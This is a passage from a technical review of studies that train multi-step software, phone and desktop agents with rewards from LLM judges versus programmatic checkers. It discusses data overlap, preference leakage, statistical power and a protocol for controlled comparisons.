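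| All three | 76.6 | 74.2 | 85.1 |
| All three, cross-fitted | 75.9 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| Web attempts only | 76.7 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| Hard cases only | 76.8 | 74.6 | 85.0 |
| OmniGUIRewardBench only | 75.7 | 74.1 | 85.3 |

Cross-fitting means splitting the trajectories into five parts and scoring each part with a calibrator fitted on the other four. Cross-fitting changed the results very little, so the calibrator had not simply memorised the examples it was fitted on.

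The calibrator fitted only on the hard cases, which people had labelled, predicted the rules' verdicts almost as well as one fitted on those verdicts (F1 of 85.0 against 85.3). SeekJudge therefore probably didn't need the rule labels. Training just one more agent, with the calibrator fitted on human labels, would test this directly, since F1 over a mixture of tasks doesn't measure how well a judge ranks several attempts at the same task.

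### What SWE-RM's judge had already seen

The overlap is larger in SWE-RM. Shum and colleagues trained their judge on test results from four collections of software issues, including SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. They then trained the agent on problems from those two collections, and describe no step to keep the judge's training problems separate from the agent's. The judge had therefore probably seen labelled attempts at many of the problems on which it later gave rewards.

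This overlap affects the judge's rewards more than the final test. A judge trained on an issue may have learned what kind of fix passed, and so grade new attempts more accurately than it could on an unfamiliar issue. A developer whose tasks have no tests could not use those tasks to build such a judge. The judge-only arm therefore shows how well a judge can replace tests at training time after learning from those tests, which is easier than replacing them altogether.

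The judge may also have learned some of the test repositories' conventions during training. Its training data covered about 170 repositories, and the sample prompt printed in the paper comes from specreduce, a package in the Astropy project. Astropy's main library is one of the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. Related packages often share coding standards and ways of writing tests, so this overlap can exist even when no issue appears in both the training data and the test.

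Shum and colleagues also designed the judge using SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which they later scored the agents. They used it to compare five ratios of successes to failures, five context lengths, three mixtures of agents and seven combinations of data sources. They made these choices to optimise the judge's accuracy on the benchmark's 500 issues, so the choices could help the agents only indirectly.

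If tuning on the test benchmark had mattered much, the combined reward's lead over tests alone should have been smaller on the other four benchmarks. It was smaller in points, but agents also solved fewer tasks there. Relative to the tests-only score, the lead was larger on those four, at 7 to 12% compared with 6% on the test benchmark. These results show no clear benefit from the tuning.

The judge and the agent also started from the same Qwen3 model. A related experiment suggests that training a judge on a particular agent's attempts gives it little advantage in grading that agent. Shum and colleagues trained one judge on attempts by the agent it would later grade and another on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. The AUCs were 0.785 and 0.778 for one agent, and 0.727 and 0.728 for another. Training on a mixture of both kinds of attempt gave higher AUCs, 0.804 and 0.751.

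### When a judge copies the checker

Because SWE-RM's judge learned from test results, the score that minimises its training loss is

s(τ) = probability that the tests pass, given the trajectory τ

The judge is therefore partly a smoothed copy of the checker. It replaces one test suite's verdict with the usual verdict on attempts that look similar. Suppose nine similar-looking patches pass their tests, and a tenth fails because its test requires one exact error message. The checker gives the tenth patch 0, while the judge might give it 0.9. The judge's score corrects an unfair test if the exact wording doesn't matter, but is a mistake if it does.

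Smoothing can remove accidental errors but not consistent ones. If the tests never check documentation, patches with and without it pass equally often, and the judge learns to ignore it. Shum and colleagues removed issues that no attempt had solved, since these often have unfair tests, and expected the large dataset to average out much of the remaining noise.

An arm trained on such a judge is more like the checker arm than their names suggest. If the judge copies the checker well enough, it should produce a similar agent, which may be why the two arms nearly tied on the additional benchmarks. The near-tie is weak evidence of how a judge built without tests would perform.

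In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a judge that depends on a checker in another way. They asked GPT-4o to grade attempts at 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld, kept only the 860 trajectories on which it agreed with OSWorld's rules, and fine-tuned a smaller model on those verdicts. Discarding the disagreements removed many of GPT-4o's mistakes, but also every case in which GPT-4o was right and the rules were wrong, so the smaller judge had no examples that corrected the rules.

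A judge can learn from a checker without any change to the judge's weights. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, from August 2026, describes a method that repeatedly rewrites a judge's rubric. A model reads the attempts that the judge and the checker graded differently, along with the checker's verdicts, and proposes a rubric that would have graded them correctly. On customer-service tasks, the best of six rubrics raised agreement with the checker from 65.4% to 76.9% on the 26 attempts used to choose it.

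The improvement was smaller on 62 attempts at tasks the method had not used. The tuned rubric agreed with the checker on 77.4% of them and the original on 72.6%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.248). Less than half of the apparent gain therefore carried over to new tasks, although both samples are small. A study that chose a rubric on its own test tasks and reported agreement on those tasks could overstate it in the same way.

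With the tuned rubric, the judge passed 6 of the 52 failed attempts, down from 9 with the untuned one. With either rubric, it passed only 2 of the 10 successful attempts. Always answering "fail" would have agreed with the checker 83.9% of the time, so part of the tuning's effect may simply have been to make the judge pass fewer attempts.

An advantage of a rubric is that people can read the criteria that tuning produced. One tuned criterion counts repeated failed attempts to verify a customer's identity as a sign of failure. An agent that succeeds on the third try could still complete the task, so using the rubric as a training reward might penalize useful persistence. The study did not train any agents with the rubric.

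### How much judges favour related models

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a judge is related to the model that produced an agent's training data. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned copies of a smaller student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two sets of chat questions.

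For each pair of students, the preference leakage score averages

(win rate from the related judge − mean win rate from both judges) / mean win rate from both judges

If the two students are otherwise evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each wins 61.8% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38.2% with the other teacher. These are the results for Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini:

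| Relation or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series in the family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only ranked pairs of answers for training | 5.2% |

The effect was not universal. With GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers, the scores were −0.1% for one student model and 1.7% for another.

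Training on a judge's rewards most resembles the case in the last row of the table, because the policy learns from the judge's preferences without copying its writing. The 5.2% figure may still be too low for reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new attempts and can discover which ones the judge prefers. The bias could be larger if an agent first imitates trajectories written by the same model that later judges the test. The score was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on programming and writing.

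Preference leakage is hard to detect by asking the judge. Judges did about as well as chance at recognising their own students' answers, although a small classifier identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features roughly halved the leakage score for one pair of judges, which suggests that much of the preference is for style.

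Later studies differ on how strongly judges prefer answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it may overstate the preference for other models in the family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excluded judges' own answers and still found a preference in every family it tested. About 61% of the effect disappeared after the study accounted for the probability each judge assigned to the wording. On child-safety questions, *CAREBench* (2026) found only modest leniency towards the same family after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality.

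None of these studies trained agents on a judge's rewards. Their results apply most directly to head-to-head studies that use a judge to score the test. Programs scored the tests in the SeekJudge and SWE-RM studies, so a family preference could not directly raise those scores.

### Tests for overlap

Researchers can check for the effect of a judge's familiarity with particular software by testing agents on applications the judge never trained on. Sun and colleagues trained their judge on Chrome and tested agents on five other applications. They also tested the judge on all 339 feasible OSWorld tasks, including the 43 from its training. Its precision was 73.9% on the full set and 69.3% on professional and office software. GPT-4o, without the Chrome training, dropped by nearly as much, from 74.6% to 70.4%. The judge's lower precision on other software therefore seems to come more from tasks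 that are harder to grade than from the absence of familiar ones.

Holding out applications for testing doesn't help if researchers use those applications to choose settings. Sun and colleagues chose the weight of a penalty for wrong actions by comparing success rates on Visual Studio Code, one of the five test applications. The chosen value gave 37.7%, compared with 36.2% for the next best. These scores are consistent with 23 tasks attempted three times each, in which case the chosen value produced one more success in 69 attempts than the next best.

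Cross-fitting would address the overlap in SWE-RM. Researchers could divide the repositories into two halves, train a judge on each half, and let each judge reward only attempts at problems from the other half. Training both judges would take about as much computation as training the original. Each would probably rank attempts nearly as well as the original, because Shum and colleagues found that best-of-k selection improved little beyond about 25,000 training trajectories, and each half would have about 50,000. Calibration, however, kept improving with more data. Comparing an agent trained this way with one trained on the original judge would show how much the overlap had helped.

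A control judge from an unrelated model family can reveal whether test scores reflect a judge's preference for its own family. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports a bias only if the related judge differs from the control in the predicted direction and a 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. *CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge from the same company as the model being tested. The exclusion made no measurable difference in its data, but it is easy to apply when several judges are available. In a head-to-head study, the control judge should be unrelated to both the policies and the training judge.

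The most general safeguard is to freeze the judge before the test tasks exist. Researchers would fix its weights, prompt, threshold and calibrator, record the date, and test only on tasks written later. The judge then could not have trained on those tasks or their scripts' verdicts, and researchers could not have chosen its settings on them. It might still have trained on the repositories or belong to the same model family as the policy, so the new tasks should also come from unfamiliar repositories. New tasks are easiest to obtain for software, where developers keep reporting issues and writing tests for the fixes. For desktop tasks, someone would have to write new instructions and checking scripts, ideally without seeing how either policy behaves.

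## What a well-controlled comparison needs, and which published studies meet it

Researchers could control most of these confounds in a single experiment, and most of the safeguards are cheap. The expensive ones are having people grade the trained agents and repeating the training runs. A search found six published comparisons, and none includes enough human grading or enough repeated runs.

### The protocol

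In a well-controlled comparison, both arms start from the same model and train on the same tasks, with the same update rule and the same exclusions, so that only the grader differs. Matching these takes almost no extra work, and if any of them differ, the comparison no longer measures the effect of the grader alone.

*PRO-CUA* shows how much a difference in training data can matter. In its main comparison, the smaller judge-trained agent beat the rule-trained one by 7.7 points on the web benchmark WebVoyager, but it had also learned from failed attempts, which the rule couldn't grade. When both agents trained on the same states from successful attempts, the lead was 1.9 points with one judge and 2.1 with another. The 7.7-point lead is useful to a developer because learning from failures is a real advantage of judges, but the leads from matched training are closer to Δ, the effect of changing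 only the source of the reward.

The success measure should be independent of both rewards, which in practice means having people grade attempts without knowing which arm produced them. Grading 1,000 attempts at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. Researchers can save much of this work by running a checker and a judge on every test attempt and giving people only the disagreements, plus a random sample of the agreements to catch shared mistakes. That sample has to be fairly large. If the checker and the judge are both wrong on 2% of the attempts they agree on, checking 500 per arm adds an error of about 0.8 points to the measured gap, and checking 2,000 per arm halves that error. Researchers can skip human grading if the measure favors one arm and the other still wins clearly.

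Researchers can't match every unit of the budget at once and don't need to, so they choose one to hold equal and report the others. Rollouts are a sensible choice because both arms need them and they are slow to collect. In the phone study by Zhang and colleagues, each training step took 2,755 seconds of rollouts with the rules and 2,342 with the judge, so equal steps gave the rule arm about 18% more rollout time. The report should also cover updates, processor hours, the cost of running the judge, and the work of building both graders.

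The programmatic and judged arms need the same form of reward. Most checkers return pass or fail, so one arm should use a pass/fail version of the judge, and a third arm should use its graded version. The third arm increases the amount of training by half, and researchers who care only about the source of the reward can leave it out.

The judge should have no access to the test tasks or the checker's labels, and researchers should freeze it before training the agent. A general-purpose model with a fixed prompt meets this condition cheaply, although its original training data may include a public benchmark. Writing new test tasks would rule that out. Fine-tuning a judge under this condition requires human labels, which cost more than labels from an existing checker.

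A no-information control is an extra arm trained on, for example, shuffled rewards. It matters most when the main arms tie. If the budget is tight, this arm can have fewer runs than the others.

Finally, researchers write down their analysis plan before training starts, including the main success measure, the checkpoint to test, the number of runs, and the rules for excluding attempts. This takes perhaps a day and stops them from choosing a favourable checkpoint or success measure after seeing the results.

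### How many tasks and training runs

Suppose judge-trained policies have a true success rate of 43% and checker-trained policies have one of 40%, and both attempt the same test tasks. When one policy from each arm tries a task once, only the judge-trained policy succeeds in 11.5% of cases and only the checker-trained policy succeeds in 8.5%, so their results differ in 20% of cases.

Chance affects the measured gap in three ways:

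- Two training runs of the same arm produce different policies. Wan and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of about σ = 2 points between runs.
- The true gap differs from task to task. Assume a standard deviation of τ = 20 points.
- A policy can succeed or fail on a single attempt by luck. Assume that this contributes ω = 40 points per task, which together with τ accounts for the 20% disagreement.

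With K training runs per arm and N test tasks, each attempted once by every policy, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(2σ²/K + τ²/N + ω²/(K × N))

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need a standard error of at most 3/2.8, or 1.07 points.

| Training runs per arm | Test tasks needed | Test attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
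| 8 | 4,090 | 65,000 |
| 10 | 1,620 | 32,000 |
| 12 | 1,110 | 27,000 |
| 15 | 830 | 25,000 |
| 20 | 640 | 26,000 |

With six runs per arm, the variation between runs alone produces a standard error of 1.15 points, and adding test tasks does not reduce it. Twelve runs per arm and about 1,100 tasks is a reasonable compromise.

This design needs 24 training runs, which is a lot but not unrealistic. Wan and colleagues trained 24 policies for their main comparison, but divided them among two models, three domains and four rewards. At their rate of roughly 190 GPU hours per policy, 24 runs would take about 4,600 GPU hours, compared with 2,400 at the 100 GPU hours per run in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*.

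Finding the tasks is harder. OSWorld has 369 tasks, and AndroidWorld has 116 task templates. AndroidWorld can produce many versions of each template, but an agent that can set one alarm can probably set another, so 1,100 versions of 116 templates provide much less information than 1,100 separate tasks. The analysis has to treat versions of a template as a cluster. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* does something similar for its judges' accuracy, resampling whole tasks with all their attempts, but does not do this for the trained agents.

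Grading all 27,000 attempts by hand would take about 2,200 hours at five minutes each. If a checker and a judge agreed on 90% of them, people would need to grade the roughly 2,700 disagreements. Adding 2,000 agreements per arm would bring the total to 6,700 attempts, or about 560 hours.

Using the same test tasks for both arms greatly reduces the noise from tasks and single attempts. If each arm had its own tasks, a randomly chosen pair of attempts would differ in outcome about 49% of the time instead of 20%.

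Larger gaps need far fewer runs and tasks. Under the same assumptions, five runs per arm and about 450 tasks would detect a gap of 5 points, and two runs per arm and about 140 tasks would detect 10 points. Reducing the variation between runs also helps. If σ were 1 point instead of 2, five runs per arm and about 960 tasks would be enough for the 3-point gap. All these figures treat σ as known. Researchers who estimate it from the same experiment need slightly more runs than calculated when the figure is a dozen per arm, and many more when it is only two or three.

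A study with one run per arm and 500 tasks would have a standard error of about 3.5 points on the measured gap. It would detect a true gap of 3 points only about one time in seven. The measured gap would have to be at least 6.8 points to be statistically significant, more than twice the true value, so published significant results from such studies would exaggerate the difference. SWE-RM's main comparison is about this size.

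### Which studies make the comparison

A qualifying study has to train multi-step agents by reinforcement learning, with the reward coming only from a judge in one arm and only from a program in another. Sumyk and Kosovan's study, for example, does not qualify because it trained no agent on a programmatic checker. Five qualifying comparisons were already known. A search of the earlier work that Wan and colleagues survey, and of the six papers returned by one topical query on the preprint server arXiv, added only the phone study by Zhang and colleagues. The total of six may be too low for the field, because the search did not cover other databases or the wider web.

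Wan and colleagues claim to be the first to train on a judge instead of a benchmark's own rules and compare the two, and they explain why they exclude earlier work on computer-use agents. OpenWebRL, OS-Themis and VAGEN, the system in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, were compared only with other judges or with the untrained policy. The papers on WebJudge and on ProRe, which inspects the live environment after an attempt, left reinforcement learning to future work. StainFlow and ADMIRE add their scores to AndroidWorld's rules instead of replacing them.

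Excluding *PRO-CUA* seems right because its rule compares actions with reference actions and a GPT-5 judge measures success. The reference actions also come from the agent's own successful attempts, so the rule rewards the agent for repeating what it did before. The study is worth auditing because it compares a programmatic reward with a judged one, but it doesn't test whether a judge can replace an outcome checker.

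The claim holds less well outside computer use. In 2025, Shum and colleagues had already trained some software agents with rewards only from a judge and others with rewards only from unit tests. They also claimed to be the first to use such a judge in reinforcement learning for software agents. Their judge had learned from test results, but it replaced the tests as the training reward. Wang and colleagues also had a judge-only arm and a code-only arm in their study of agents that call tools. SeekJudge cites neither paper.

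Even among studies of phone and desktop agents, it is unclear which came first. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* and a study by Zhang and colleagues both made the same swap on AndroidWorld, also in 2026, and Wan and colleagues cite neither study.

The SeekJudge abstract instead claims that SeekJudge is the first model-based reward to match or surpass native rules on held-out tasks. The two phone studies are consistent with this claim for agents that operate graphical interfaces, because judged rewards did worse than programmatic ones in both. The claim is doubtful for agents in general, because the judge-only agent in SWE-RM roughly matched the tests-only agent on four additional benchmarks, although it finished behind on the main one.

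### How the six studies measure up

In the table, "partly" means a study meets a requirement in some experiments or in some respects. "Enough runs and tasks" means enough to detect a gap of about 3 points.

| Study | Same tasks and starting model | Independent, blind success measure | Equal budget, full cost reported | Same reward form | Judge without test tasks or checker labels | Enough runs and tasks | No-information control | Analysis fixed in advance |
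|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | Met | Unmet | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not reported | Not reported |
| MobileJudgeBench | Met | Unmet | Partly | Met | Partly | Unmet | Not reported | Not reported |
| SWE-RM | Met | Unmet | Partly | Unmet | Unmet | Partly | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agent World Model | Met | Partly | Partly | Not in main text | Met | Partly | Not in main text | Not in main text |
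| *PRO-CUA* | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Met | Not in main text | Not in main text | Not in main text |
| GSAR | Met | Unmet | Partly | Met | Partly | Unmet | Not in main text | Not in main text |

No study fully meets more than two of the eight requirements, but counting the requirements met is a poor way to rank the studies. SeekJudge meets only one, but its developers did more than most to test their result, with repeated runs, a pass/fail version of the reward, and a second calibrator.

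Five studies changed the reward while keeping the starting model and tasks the same. *PRO-CUA* did so only in its smaller experiment with matched states.

*Success measure.* Four studies scored their agents with the same kind of program that rewarded one arm. Wang and colleagues came closer to an independent measure by testing on three outside benchmarks whose scoring had supplied neither reward, although the scores did not come from people grading blind. *PRO-CUA* measured success with GPT-5, which did not supply the training rewards, but one of the two judges in its matched experiment was GPT-5-mini, a model from the same family.

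Zhang and colleagues did use human grading in another experiment. They built a benchmark of 86 phone tasks, trained agents on half of them, and had both people and their judge assess the trained agents. The two assessments showed similar trends. However, that experiment compared different judges and had no rule-trained arm, so it can't show whether human grading would have reversed the advantage of rule-based rewards on AndroidWorld.

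*Budget.* Every study reports part of the cost:

- Wan and colleagues gave each arm the same number of steps and reported the processor time for training their judge, but not the bill for the larger models that labelled its training data.
- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* gives the processor time for each arm but no price for the judges' calls during training.
- Shum and colleagues reported the time needed to train the judge, but not the GPU hours for training the agents.
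- Wang and colleagues gave prices for judging and for writing checkers. They trained their largest agent for only 32 steps, against a maximum of 96, and the main text doesn't specify whether all three rewards got the same number at each size.
- *PRO-CUA* gave each arm ten rounds of 256 tasks, but the judge arm got more training examples out of them.
- Zhang and colleagues reported the time per step but not the cost of preparing the judge's reference screenshots.

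*Reward form.* Every arm in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* received pass/fail rewards. Zhang and colleagues used a pass/fail judge and applied both graders after each action. Both rewards in *PRO-CUA* graded single actions. Wan and colleagues gave both rewards the same form in one of their six settings. Shum and colleagues compared a reward based on test results with a continuous score from a judge, and trained no agent on a pass/fail version of the judge. The judge-only reward in Agent World Model may have allowed partial credit, as the combined reward did, but the main text doesn't make this clear.

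**Judge.** Wang and colleagues and *PRO-CUA* prompted general-purpose models and did not train them on the test benchmarks or on a checker's verdicts. GPT-5 also wrote the checkers for Agent World Model, but not the outside tests. The phone judges in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* were general-purpose models too, but the researchers had studied the judges' settings on human-labelled attempts that included AndroidWorld tasks. This probably had little effect, because they kept the default of 48 screenshots even though 16 larger ones gave slightly better accuracy.

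The judge built by Zhang and colleagues had more direct help, because it compared attempts with a marked screenshot of the finished task. The 42 training tasks were also part of the test suite. The other two judges learned from checkers. SeekJudge did so through the calibrator fitted on OSWorld's rule labels, and SWE-RM's judge did so through test results on much of the material that the agent later trained on.

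*Runs and tasks.* Wan and colleagues repeated some training runs but tested on only 58 tasks. Shum and colleagues used 500 issues in their main test but reported no repeated runs. Wang and colleagues trained agents of three sizes, which shows whether a result recurs across models but not how much runs of the same model vary. Both phone studies tested on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested each policy three times but appears to have trained each arm only once. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents trained with rules scored 2.6 points higher, a difference of three tasks if each agent attempted each task once.

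None of the studies includes a no-information control. The closest is the agent that Shum and colleagues trained on a poorly calibrated judge, whose scores still carried some information. None of the studies describes an analysis plan written before training either. Wan and colleagues did choose the weight on SeekJudge's step scores before training and tried no other value, so they could not have tuned that weight to the results.

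Researchers could close some of these gaps without new training. If they kept their test attempts, people could still grade them blind. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, the final policy trained on the rules and the one trained on GPT-5-mini's judgments each made 348 test attempts. Grading all 696 would take about 58 hours at five minutes an attempt, and would show how much of the rule-trained policy's 6.6-point lead remains when people, rather than AndroidWorld's own scripts, judge the attempts.
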